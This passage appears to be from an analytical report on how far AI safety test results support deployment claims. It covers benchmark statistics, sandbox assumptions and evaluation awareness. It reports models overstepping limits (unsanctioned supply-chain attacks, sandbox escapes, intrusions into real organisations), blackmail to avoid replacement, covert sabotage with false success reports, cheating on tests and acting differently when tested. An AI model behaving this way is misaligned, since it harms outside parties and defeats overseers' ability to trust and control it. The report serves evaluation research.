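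- Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to detect the differences that matter for safety.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment.
- Structural generalisation: good results carry over to inputs that differ from the tested ones in form, such as the same request in another language.

Kaur calculates the probability that a model with a given rate of harmful outputs would produce none in n independent tests, and so pass, as shown in the table. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

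| Harm rate | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is thus strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, and almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur also expresses this as a change in belief. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is p or half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

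[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If n is 520, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7% when p is 1%, but only to about 43% when p is 0.1%. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should support claims about such rare harms with other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. Suppose an old model has a harm rate of 1% and a new one has a rate of 0.5%. A test set's statistical power is the probability that it detects this improvement. Power ranges from 14.9% to 59.3% across the eight sets, and a developer would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80%. These figures depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed based on published estimates. The sets also measure different things; for example, the smallest, XSTest, checks whether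 a model refuses harmless requests.

Skilled red-teamers can learn more from far fewer attempts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Red-teamers therefore need to measure how often their methods succeed against both kinds of model, for instance by trying them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. They should also count a campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

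A related problem is that similar prompts in a fixed test set reduce the effective sample size. If a set contains groups of ten variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9. The coding agent's 2,000 runs would then provide about as much evidence as 1,050 independent runs.

Few developers publish enough for others to make such corrections. In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI companies issued between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. It came from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328. Since the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, the share of harmful responses cannot be calculated from these counts. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were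 correlated.

To examine distributional validity, Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled those messages. The test sets therefore do not represent ordinary use, but they may still represent the real attacks they were designed to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

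Kaur also makes Srivastava's main point in a simpler form. Harm may occur only on a set of inputs that is very unlikely in the tests and very likely in use, so a clean test record puts no limit on harm in use without a further assumption linking the two settings. The logic had the same gap between the test record r and the conclusion □Safe, and the missing premise was □(r ⊃ Safe).

### Models that nobody has reason to expect

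One objection is that this reasoning would undermine nearly all knowledge from experience. A bridge might collapse only on a date that has not yet come, and a medicine might poison only people whose surnames did not appear in the trial. Past observations cannot strictly rule out such things, but people do not close bridges or withdraw medicines because of them. Srivastava concedes that the preprint constructs worst-case models and that its bounds do not imply typical trained models have such triggers.

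The objection is right that a mere possibility is not evidence of danger. But people dismiss the date-sensitive bridge based on both traffic records and their knowledge that the way steel carries weight doesn't depend on the date. A safety case needs a comparable reason for excluding models with dangerous triggers, because its reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe. Developers know much less about how training shapes a model than engineers know about steel. Snow and linked folders are also much more plausible triggers than surnames, and some real models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

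Suppose that before testing, a reviewer gives the coding agent a 1% chance of having the fault with links. A faulty agent would pass all 10,000 tests about 90% of the time, so a clean record lowers her estimate only to about 0.9%. If she had started at 20%, she would end at about 18%. Her conclusion depends almost entirely on what she believed before the tests, so the safety case must defend that belief.

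Engineers who certify aircraft software have a way to include such a reason in the calculation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, let f be the probability that a program has no faults of the kind that matters, and q the probability that a faulty program fails on any one use. The probability that the program gets through n independent uses without failing is

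f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but f stays the same. If engineers have good grounds for putting f at 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even over a billion uses. No feasible amount of testing could establish this on its own. The value of f also does not depend on who the users are, provided that "no faults" covers every input they might send.

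Rushby and colleagues expect confidence in f to come from careful examination of requirements, specifications and code. They present this as a theory and propose experiments to test whether certifiers can assign credible values to f. A developer could probably defend a high value for the gate from the previous section, since it has six rules and a proof. Defending a high value for the coding agent would be very hard, because no specification explains why a trained model does what it does.

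Zhao and colleagues apply a similar idea to self-driving cars. They suggest that confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that stop the car and may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify them conventionally. An assessor then states only what she can justify, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method uses whichever fuller set of beliefs consistent with this statement gives the least favourable conclusion. This prevents her from accidentally adding unsupported optimism.

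Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system's reliability. If she allows for the possibility that test results are correlated, a growing record of success eventually makes her less confident that the system is reliable enough. One possible explanation is that a long clean record may also suggest that the tests keep repeating one another.

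People who find worst-case reasoning too pessimistic can point to methods that have predicted the behaviour of real models quite well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful output, even if it has not yet done so. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. After a suitable transformation, those probabilities rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they can be extrapolated to much larger numbers of prompts. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The experiments used models from 2024. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success using a random 30% of 7,725 prompts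 to predict the risk from the rest.

These methods improve greatly on the 3/n formula, which uses only the fact that no test failed. But Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in tests and in deployment come from the same distribution, and a random split of one set of prompts makes this true by design. The method can predict what happens when a million people use the coding agent the way the testers did, but not what happens in the office with linked folders if no test task contained a link.

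## What a sandbox result supports

A clean test record is weak evidence about untested settings, but a failure in a sandbox can settle a question. By the law □A ⊃ A, a property that holds in every context also holds in the sandbox. If the coding agent deletes one outside file there, the unrestricted claim is false:

¬Safe ⊢ ¬□Safe.

Clean runs do not permit the opposite step, from Safe to □Safe.

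A failure refutes a conditional claim only if the condition held at the time. Suppose the agent deletes an outside file on a virtual machine where the block on outside writes, h, is off. The deletion refutes □Safe but not □(h ⊃ Safe). If the block had been on, the deletion would have refuted both. Testers therefore need to record the settings of every run to know which claims a failure counts against. A single failure is also weak evidence against a claim about frequency. For example, one deletion in 2,000 tasks is compatible with a claimed rate of at most one in 1,000.

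A single success refutes the claim that a model is unable to do something, but repeated failure doesn't prove it, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges graded "Elite". That result alone would have been a poor basis for arguing that Astra is unable to defeat well-defended targets. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the same model had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network. The two results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different.

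### Failures caused by the test

A sandbox result that refutes a safety claim also depends on premises. For example, if a nightly clean-up job on the virtual machine empties a shared folder while the coding agent is working, the monitor may wrongly attribute the deletion to the agent and log a failure that never happened. The testers may also have set up the machine in a way that no customer could reproduce. In that case, a deletion refutes "safe in every context" only if the claim was meant to cover such machines.

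AISI's December test shows how an error in the set-up can change what a result means. A configuration error started the models further inside the simulated network, called Zero Energy, than AISI intended. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

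The results still refute the claim that these models cannot take over a hardened network once they have some access to its internal systems. They don't show whether the models could have done it from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Other features of the test favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran without their safeguards, that no security team responded to the attack, and that AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation. But AISI thinks bigger budgets, better scaffolding or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The net effect of these differences is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber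 Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

A model can also succeed in a capability test by cheating, which AISI defines as reaching the goal through an action outside the task or against its rules. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. A model that finds a published solution online has not shown that it could have worked out the solution itself. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so reviewers need to see what the models did as well as the score.

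### An eight-part description of the experiment

Singh and colleagues offer a framework for keeping track of such assumptions. They describe a sandbox as a list of eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

| Component | Meaning | Test of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| U | The system under test | Release 4 of the agent, including its model and scaffolding |
| E | The environment | A virtual machine with an invented software project |
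| B | The boundary | Isolation of the virtual machine from the developer's network |
| C | What the testers can vary | Tasks, folder layouts and permissions |
| M | Monitoring | A log of every file operation |
| I | Means of intervention | A supervisor who can halt a run |
| A | Preserved evidence | Logs, task list and exact software versions |
| R | Residual risk | Folder layouts that no task included |

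The last row can include only risks that somebody has noticed. If nobody thought about links to other folders, R will not mention them.

Singh and colleagues then specify the form of claim that a sandbox can support. In sandbox S, under stated assumptions, interventions and measurements, system U has property P on the tasks that the testers ran, with a stated uncertainty. The deployment claim, D, is a separate statement, and the observations support it only as far as the assumptions justify. For the coding agent, P is that it deleted no outside file in 2,000 tasks, and D is that it deletes none on customers' computers. This is the gap between the test record r and □Safe again, but Singh and colleagues divide the missing premise into six kinds of assumption:

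- Fidelity: the sandbox reproduces the features of the real setting that matter to the claim. For example, the virtual machine handles links and permissions as customers' computers do.
- Coverage: the tests include the events and attacks that the claim is about, such as projects with linked folders.
- Observability: the monitors can detect a failure. The log must include deletions by programs that the agent starts.
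- Containment: the limits on harm hold during the test, so the agent cannot reach anything outside the virtual machine.
- Transfer: there is a reason to extend the results from the tested tasks to the customers' tasks.
- Governance: suitable people review the evidence, and there is a defined way for it to affect the decision to release.

Stating an assumption helps reviewers work out which part of a safety case a counterexample undermines, though it doesn't make the assumption true. Suppose a customer reports a deletion of a kind that the testers' log could not record. The observability assumption was false, and the 2,000 runs may contain similar deletions that nobody saw. If the deletion instead came from a folder layout that no task included, the record of the 2,000 runs is still accurate, but it covers less than the developer thought.

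### A claim is no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence

To grade the evidence for a claim, Singh and colleagues use 15 dimensions, which include observability, containment, reproducibility and network realism. A reviewer grades each one as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, and counts unclear evidence as Absent. Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument for D, and let e(d) be the grade for dimension d. The grade for the claim can be no higher than

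L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

The lowest grade sets the limit, so raising any other grade doesn't change it. If several dimensions share the lowest grade, all of them have to improve before the limit can rise.

The rule sets an upper limit on the strength of a claim, not a probability of safety. A claim can be weaker than each of its supports because small doubts about separate components add up. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a claim graded Strong on every dimension may lack sufficient support, because the dimensions can interact.

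A developer could also get a better grade from the same tests by leaving a dimension with a poor grade out of Rel(D). Singh and colleagues forbid omitting a dimension because of its grade, and require a reason for each choice based on the hazards and any applicable standards. Honest reviewers could still disagree, because choosing the dimensions and grading them both take judgement.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to four examples. They grade the evidence each test would provide if it were set up as they describe, and run no new experiments.

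| Test | Tempting claim | Bottleneck | Limit | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in CARLA, a traffic simulator | It can drive safely in a city. | Hardware timing and correspondence with real roads | Weak | It handled the simulated traffic. |
| An attack detector on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed | It will protect another water plant. | Likely attacks on the other plant, and transfer between plants | Weak | It behaved this way on this plant, against these attacks. |
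| Software agents in WebArena and ToolSandbox, which provide websites and tools for testing | They are safe to use with real accounts. | Evidence that permission controls would contain them on real accounts | Absent | They completed tasks with the sandbox's tools. |
| A robot controlled by an AI model and tested mainly in simulation | It can work safely beside people. | Contact forces, timing, and coverage of attacks and faults | Weak | It performed this way on ordinary tasks in the tested conditions. |

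The water-treatment example uses real controllers and instruments, so it is much more realistic than a simulation, but its grade is still Weak because the claim is about a different plant. In the robot example, the testers compare some simulated tasks with the same tasks in reality, which raises the grade for transfer of ordinary tasks to Moderate. The claim about working beside people remains Weak because it also depends on how hard the robot presses and how quickly it stops.

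Evidence that sandbox results transfer to deployment is often weak. Singh and colleagues graded whole families of sandboxes against typical deployment claims, and no family was rated Strong for how well its simulated results matched real ones.

### The coding agent's grade

The coding agent is most like the agents in WebArena and ToolSandbox. Its developer may have Strong evidence for observability and reproducibility, because it logged every file operation and kept every version. But the claim that the agent deletes no outside files on customers' computers also requires evidence that something limits what it can do there. The developer has no such evidence, so the rating for that limit is Absent, and another two million runs on the same virtual machine would not raise the rating.

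The claim h ⊃ Safe depends on different evidence. Singh and colleagues discuss systems in which a separate control, such as a hardware interlock, enforces a safety limit on a learned component. Evidence about the component's perception may then be unnecessary, but only if the control does not share the component's weaknesses. For example, a robot's emergency stop is not independent if it relies on the same camera as the robot. The operating system's block doesn't rely on the language model's judgement, so the developer can leave the model's behaviour out of Rel(D).

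Somebody still has to show that the control works before it gets a better grade. The 2,000 programming tasks are a poor way to do this, since the agent probably never tried to write outside its workspace in most of them. The developer would learn more from a short program that tries every known way of deleting a file, run on each supported operating system with the block on. The customer would then only need to confirm that the block is on and that her operating system was tested.

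### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The same questions apply to a real result, reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that the target uses. AISI asked a pre-release version of the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, to find out whether it would attack anything outside the permitted scope. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the model did could affect a real system. AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block unauthorised attacks, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

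According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. The older models had lower rates, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, which makes its zero rate less reassuring.

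When AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the attacks became much less common but did not stop. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

These results refute the claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope on every input when its classifiers are off. "Every input" includes the text that AISI's simulator produced, even though the developers in that text did not exist.

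The results are much weaker evidence about harm. A real supply-chain attack has to get past the people who maintain the software. In AISI's test, a language model played those people, and it may have been easier or harder to fool than real maintainers. The 29.2% figure also depends on the scenarios AISI chose, so it does not estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concludes only that such attacks are possible outside a simulation.

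Even the ranking of the models may not carry over to other settings. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many of the more serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Astra could behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise. So anyone who claims in a safety case that Astra is "safer than its predecessor" has to specify the setting.

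Several hypotheses also differ between AISI's test and the product that OpenAI sells:

| Condition | AISI's test | Public product |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | On |
| Model | Pre-release version | Released version, with stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk |
| Task | A cybersecurity evaluation | Whatever the user asks for |
| People and systems outside | Simulated | Real |
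| Requests for permission | Answered automatically | Answered by the user, or by software if nobody is watching |

OpenAI's classifiers were off in AISI's test, so the test neither supports nor refutes the claim that Astra completes no such attack whenever they are on. But the test does make that condition more important, because a developer who wants to make this claim cannot rely on the model's own restraint and needs direct evidence that the classifiers catch the behaviour. AISI suggests that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary, and warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

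In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Tests that were not isolated

Full simulation has the advantage that the model has nothing real to attack. Several other tests in 2026 relied on a boundary between the model and the internet, but in some of them the boundary was missing.

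Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

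The containment assumption failed, and poor observability then hid the failure. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until it searched its records in July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The testers intended to measure how well a model could attack a fictional target, and the scores from these six runs do not measure that. Six runs out of 141,006 would hardly change an average, but Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real system. The six exclude any run in which a model had an open connection and did no harm with it, even though the assumption of isolation was false in that run too.

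The false instructions also make the models' conduct harder to interpret. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe everything as a simulation has made a factual mistake. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This view is reasonable for the internal research model, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It fits Claude Mythos 5 less clearly, because that model recognised early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 real systems.

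Anthropic's explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued the attack, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. These runs refute the claim that Opus 4.7 always stops when it realises its target is real, and nobody can dismiss them on the grounds that the target was artificial. They do not refute a claim about the public product, because the usual classifiers and monitoring were off. Anthropic states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but a reviewer should ask for a test.

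Reviewers also had only Anthropic's account of most of the evidence. The company planned to release one lightly edited transcript and was discussing a fuller review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In Singh and colleagues' terms, this is a question of governance because an outside review could support or correct Anthropic's interpretation.

OpenAI had a similar problem in a test by Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved a name shared by a fictional company and a real website. When several developers use the same testing firm, one kind of mistake can weaken the evidence in several safety cases,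 so their test results may be less independent than they appear.

Anthropic checked its records because of an incident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Containment rested on an inability claim about the systems under test, namely that the models could not get out. The testers were trying to find out how capable the models were at cyberattacks, but the test was safe only if the models were not capable enough to escape.

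Singh and colleagues distinguish between a breach of containment, which allows harm outside the sandbox, and corruption of the evidence, which makes the record misleading. A breakout can cause both. It is strong evidence that the model can escape that sandbox, but it may also invalidate the model's score, because the model is no longer doing the task under the conditions the testers set. Developers can test for escapes directly, and AISI introduced a benchmark for doing so in March 2026. A successful escape on the benchmark shows that the boundary is inadequate, but a model that fails to escape might still be able to do so by a route the benchmark doesn't include.

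AISI had its own incident in July, but according to its *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Some of the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Willison, who writes about software and AI, found this unsurprising given the set-up. AISI had not assumed that the agents were isolated, so isolation had not failed. It had relied on the agents to stay within the exercise, which a test of an agent's behaviour cannot take for granted.

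Axios reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Any one of them would be enough to refute a claim that the agents never do this. The researchers traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so an estimate of the failure rate should not treat them as 19 independent failures.

Testers can avoid relying on a model's restraint by cutting it off from anything real, but this usually makes the test less realistic. In its Zero Energy tests, AISI disabled internet access and used a network without the cloud services that most organisations depend on. Under the weakest-link rule, stronger containment does not strengthen a deployment claim whose weakest evidence is about fidelity or transfer, and it may weaken that evidence further.

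The coding agent's developer faces the same choice over files in online storage. Testing the agent in a virtual machine with no internet connection cannot show whether it would delete them. The developer could set up an imitation storage service inside the virtual machine and fill an account with decoy files, but would then need evidence that the imitation responds to the agent's requests as the real service does.

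## Whether a model behaves in use as it did in tests

Even if the test imitated the storage service perfectly, the coding agent might leave the decoy files alone and still delete a customer's files in use. A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and test results are evidence about use only if the model follows the same policy in both. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls this a stationarity assumption and points out that safety testers often leave it unstated.

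A released model with the same weights as the tested one computes the same function, but it may still behave differently in use because its input may reveal whether the task is a test. That input is the whole interaction, including the wording of the task, the tools and the file names. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats "test or use" as a hidden variable that a model may be able to infer. A model that is safe only when it infers that it is being tested could leave the same test record as one that is safe everywhere.

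Santos-Grueiro also offers a theorem that the less an interaction reveals about whether it is a test, the less expected harm can differ between tests and use. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because it allows the same action to do different harm in the two settings, so expected harm can differ even if the agent behaves identically. The theorem is correct if the same action does the same harm in both settings and tests and use are equally likely beforehand. Even then, calculating how much a long interaction reveals is generally infeasible.

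### When the test is part of the input

An ordinary change in inputs, such as the appearance of linked folders, can also make test results misleading. A tester who thinks of linked folders can add some to the test, but she cannot add the feature "this is not a test", because every test lacks it. At best, she can build a test that the agent mistakes for real use.

If the agent believed it was being tested throughout the 2,000 clean runs, the runs support a claim about how it behaves when it believes that, and most customers cannot show that this condition holds in their own use. More runs of the same kind would not help. In the terms of Srivastava's bounds, the trigger is then missing from the tests by design.

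Suppose instead that the agent took 1,900 of the tasks for tests and the other 100 for real work. Only those 100 runs are direct evidence of how it behaves when it takes a task for real work. By the 3/n formula, they rule out deletion rates above 3%, whereas all 2,000 runs together seemed to rule out rates above 0.15%.

A model can behave differently in tests and in use without being deceitful. If it saw many exam-style tasks in training, it may have learned to be careful with them. It may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake. And it can be wrong about its situation, like Claude Mythos 5, which persuaded itself that a real attack was part of a simulation.

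### How often models recognise tests

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The report lists this among the main developments since the first edition a year earlier. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including some nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

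The most direct comparison of tests with use comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured three things in both GPT-5.2's ordinary ChatGPT conversations and a range of standard tests.

| Measure | Standard tests | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the full record, classified it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
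| The model stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how people were overseeing it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect score shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it considered whether it was being tested while doing the tasks. Its errors on real conversations seemed to occur mostly when people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

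A model's statements can also differ from its internal representations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They applied the probe to messages from real users and to questions from an honesty test. In all six open-weight models, the probe at its best layer ranked a random user message as more like real use than a random test question over 70% of the time. But the messages and questions also differ in subject and style, and the probe may partly be detecting those differences.

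The same models rarely mentioned being tested. When they answered 1,000 of the honesty questions three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognized a test. The probe's score barely predicted which responses contained such a sign. So an evaluator who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning cannot conclude that the model believes the task is real.

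Training seems to make models mention more often that they are being tested. In Olmo3-32B, whose intermediate versions are public, Heidari and colleagues found at least a weak sign of this awareness in 0.9% of responses from the version with only initial training and 6.1% of responses from the final reasoning version. In more capable models, the rate can be high enough to stop an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

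### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model might recognise every test and still behave the same way in use, so its test results would carry over. A safety case therefore has to address whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

The best-known evidence on whether a model behaves in use as it did in tests comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). In a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In 500 runs, its instructions also told it to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before proceeding. The model stated that the scenario was real in 21.4% of runs, and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. In the remaining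 runs it did not commit to either answer.

This difference is large, but it doesn't establish that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not control which runs the model took for real. In some runs the model may have taken the threat more seriously from the start, which could have led both to the statement that the scenario was real and to the blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

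The notice is better evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled whether it appeared. With the notice, Opus 4 used blackmail in at most about 30% of all runs, even assuming it did so every time it did not commit itself. Without the notice, it used blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. If the prompts were otherwise alike, raising the possibility of a test greatly reduced the blackmail. But the notice also told the model to stop and deliberate, which may have had its own effect. A control notice that asked it to deliberate about something else would help separate the two effects.

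A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found no such pattern in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model played a research agent whose objections to an experiment had been overruled, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a file so that the procedure it objected to had no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 runs and secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight.

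With numbers this small, a substantial effect in either direction could go undetected. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often suspected it was being tested. Of the 11 other models, only one acted covertly, and it did so in a single run. Lynch and colleagues cannot rule out that the suspicion and the sabotage both came from recognising the scenario as artificial. If they did, the test may exaggerate how often the model would sabotage real work, whereas the blackmail test may have understated the danger.

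Lynch and colleagues add that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. A lower score could mean that newer models are less willing to blackmail people, or that they recognise a famous test.

Researchers can get stronger evidence about cause by changing a model's internal state directly. Heidari and colleagues did this in four of their models by adding the probe's direction to the model's internal numbers while it wrote. Pushing a model towards "this is a test" raised its average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Because the researchers chose the push, this is good evidence that the direction influences what models say about being tested. However, they did not measure whether the models behaved more safely. A study of behaviour would also need to check that the push had not simply damaged the model, since strong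 pushes made some models produce empty responses.

Santos-Grueiro measured behaviour in small open models with deliberately planted faults, such as writing insecure code only when a cue about the date appeared. Further training made it harder to read from the models' internal state which setting they were in. In these controlled cases, the training could suppress the faults without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But in some cases the fault disappeared while the setting was still readable, so the training may have worked in some other way. Planted faults are also weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces a model that behaves well only when tested.

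### From benchmark scores to agents in use

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask what the model would do, rather than placing the model in that situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that these questionnaires depend on two assumptions. Situation-generalisation is the assumption that we can be sufficiently confident that the model's behaviour carries over across the relevant real-world situations. Scaffold-generalisation is the assumption that the model's answers match what it does once it has tools, memory and the rest of its scaffolding.

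Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire describes the planned replacement and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would have to notice the replacement in an email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chat, and would not be given two answers to choose from. They direct most of their argument against scaffold-generalisation and concede that the evidence is preliminary. They count evaluation awareness as a problem for situation-generalisation that most benchmarks also face.

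The coding agent's developer avoids the problem with scaffolding if the tested agent has the same tools and instructions as the released one. This is an advantage of testing what the agent does instead of asking it whether it would delete a customer's files. But the developer still needs situation-generalisation, because the virtual machine is only one situation.

Running a complete agent doesn't guarantee that its score carries over, either. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs from agent benchmarks and checked what they found against reports by evaluation organisations. They identify four threats to external validity:

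- Brittleness: small changes to the prompt, scaffolding or budget can reverse a result.
- Bottlenecks: one local obstacle can stop an agent in use even as its scores rise. Web agents, for example, get stuck on pop-ups and on puzzles meant to keep out bots.
- Hidden progress: an agent may take capable steps that do not affect its final score.
- Unmeasured quality: in one study they cite, maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark.

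Because of these threats, an agent may do better or worse in use than its test score suggests. The threats mostly concern capability, but Kirgis and colleagues make a related point about safety. A coding agent that fails a task through a small syntax error gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project. Logs would show the difference. They would also show whether an agent had tried and failed to delete an outside file, which the developer's count of successful deletions would leave out. However, logs from tests cannot establish what the agent does in use unless someone compares them with logs from use.

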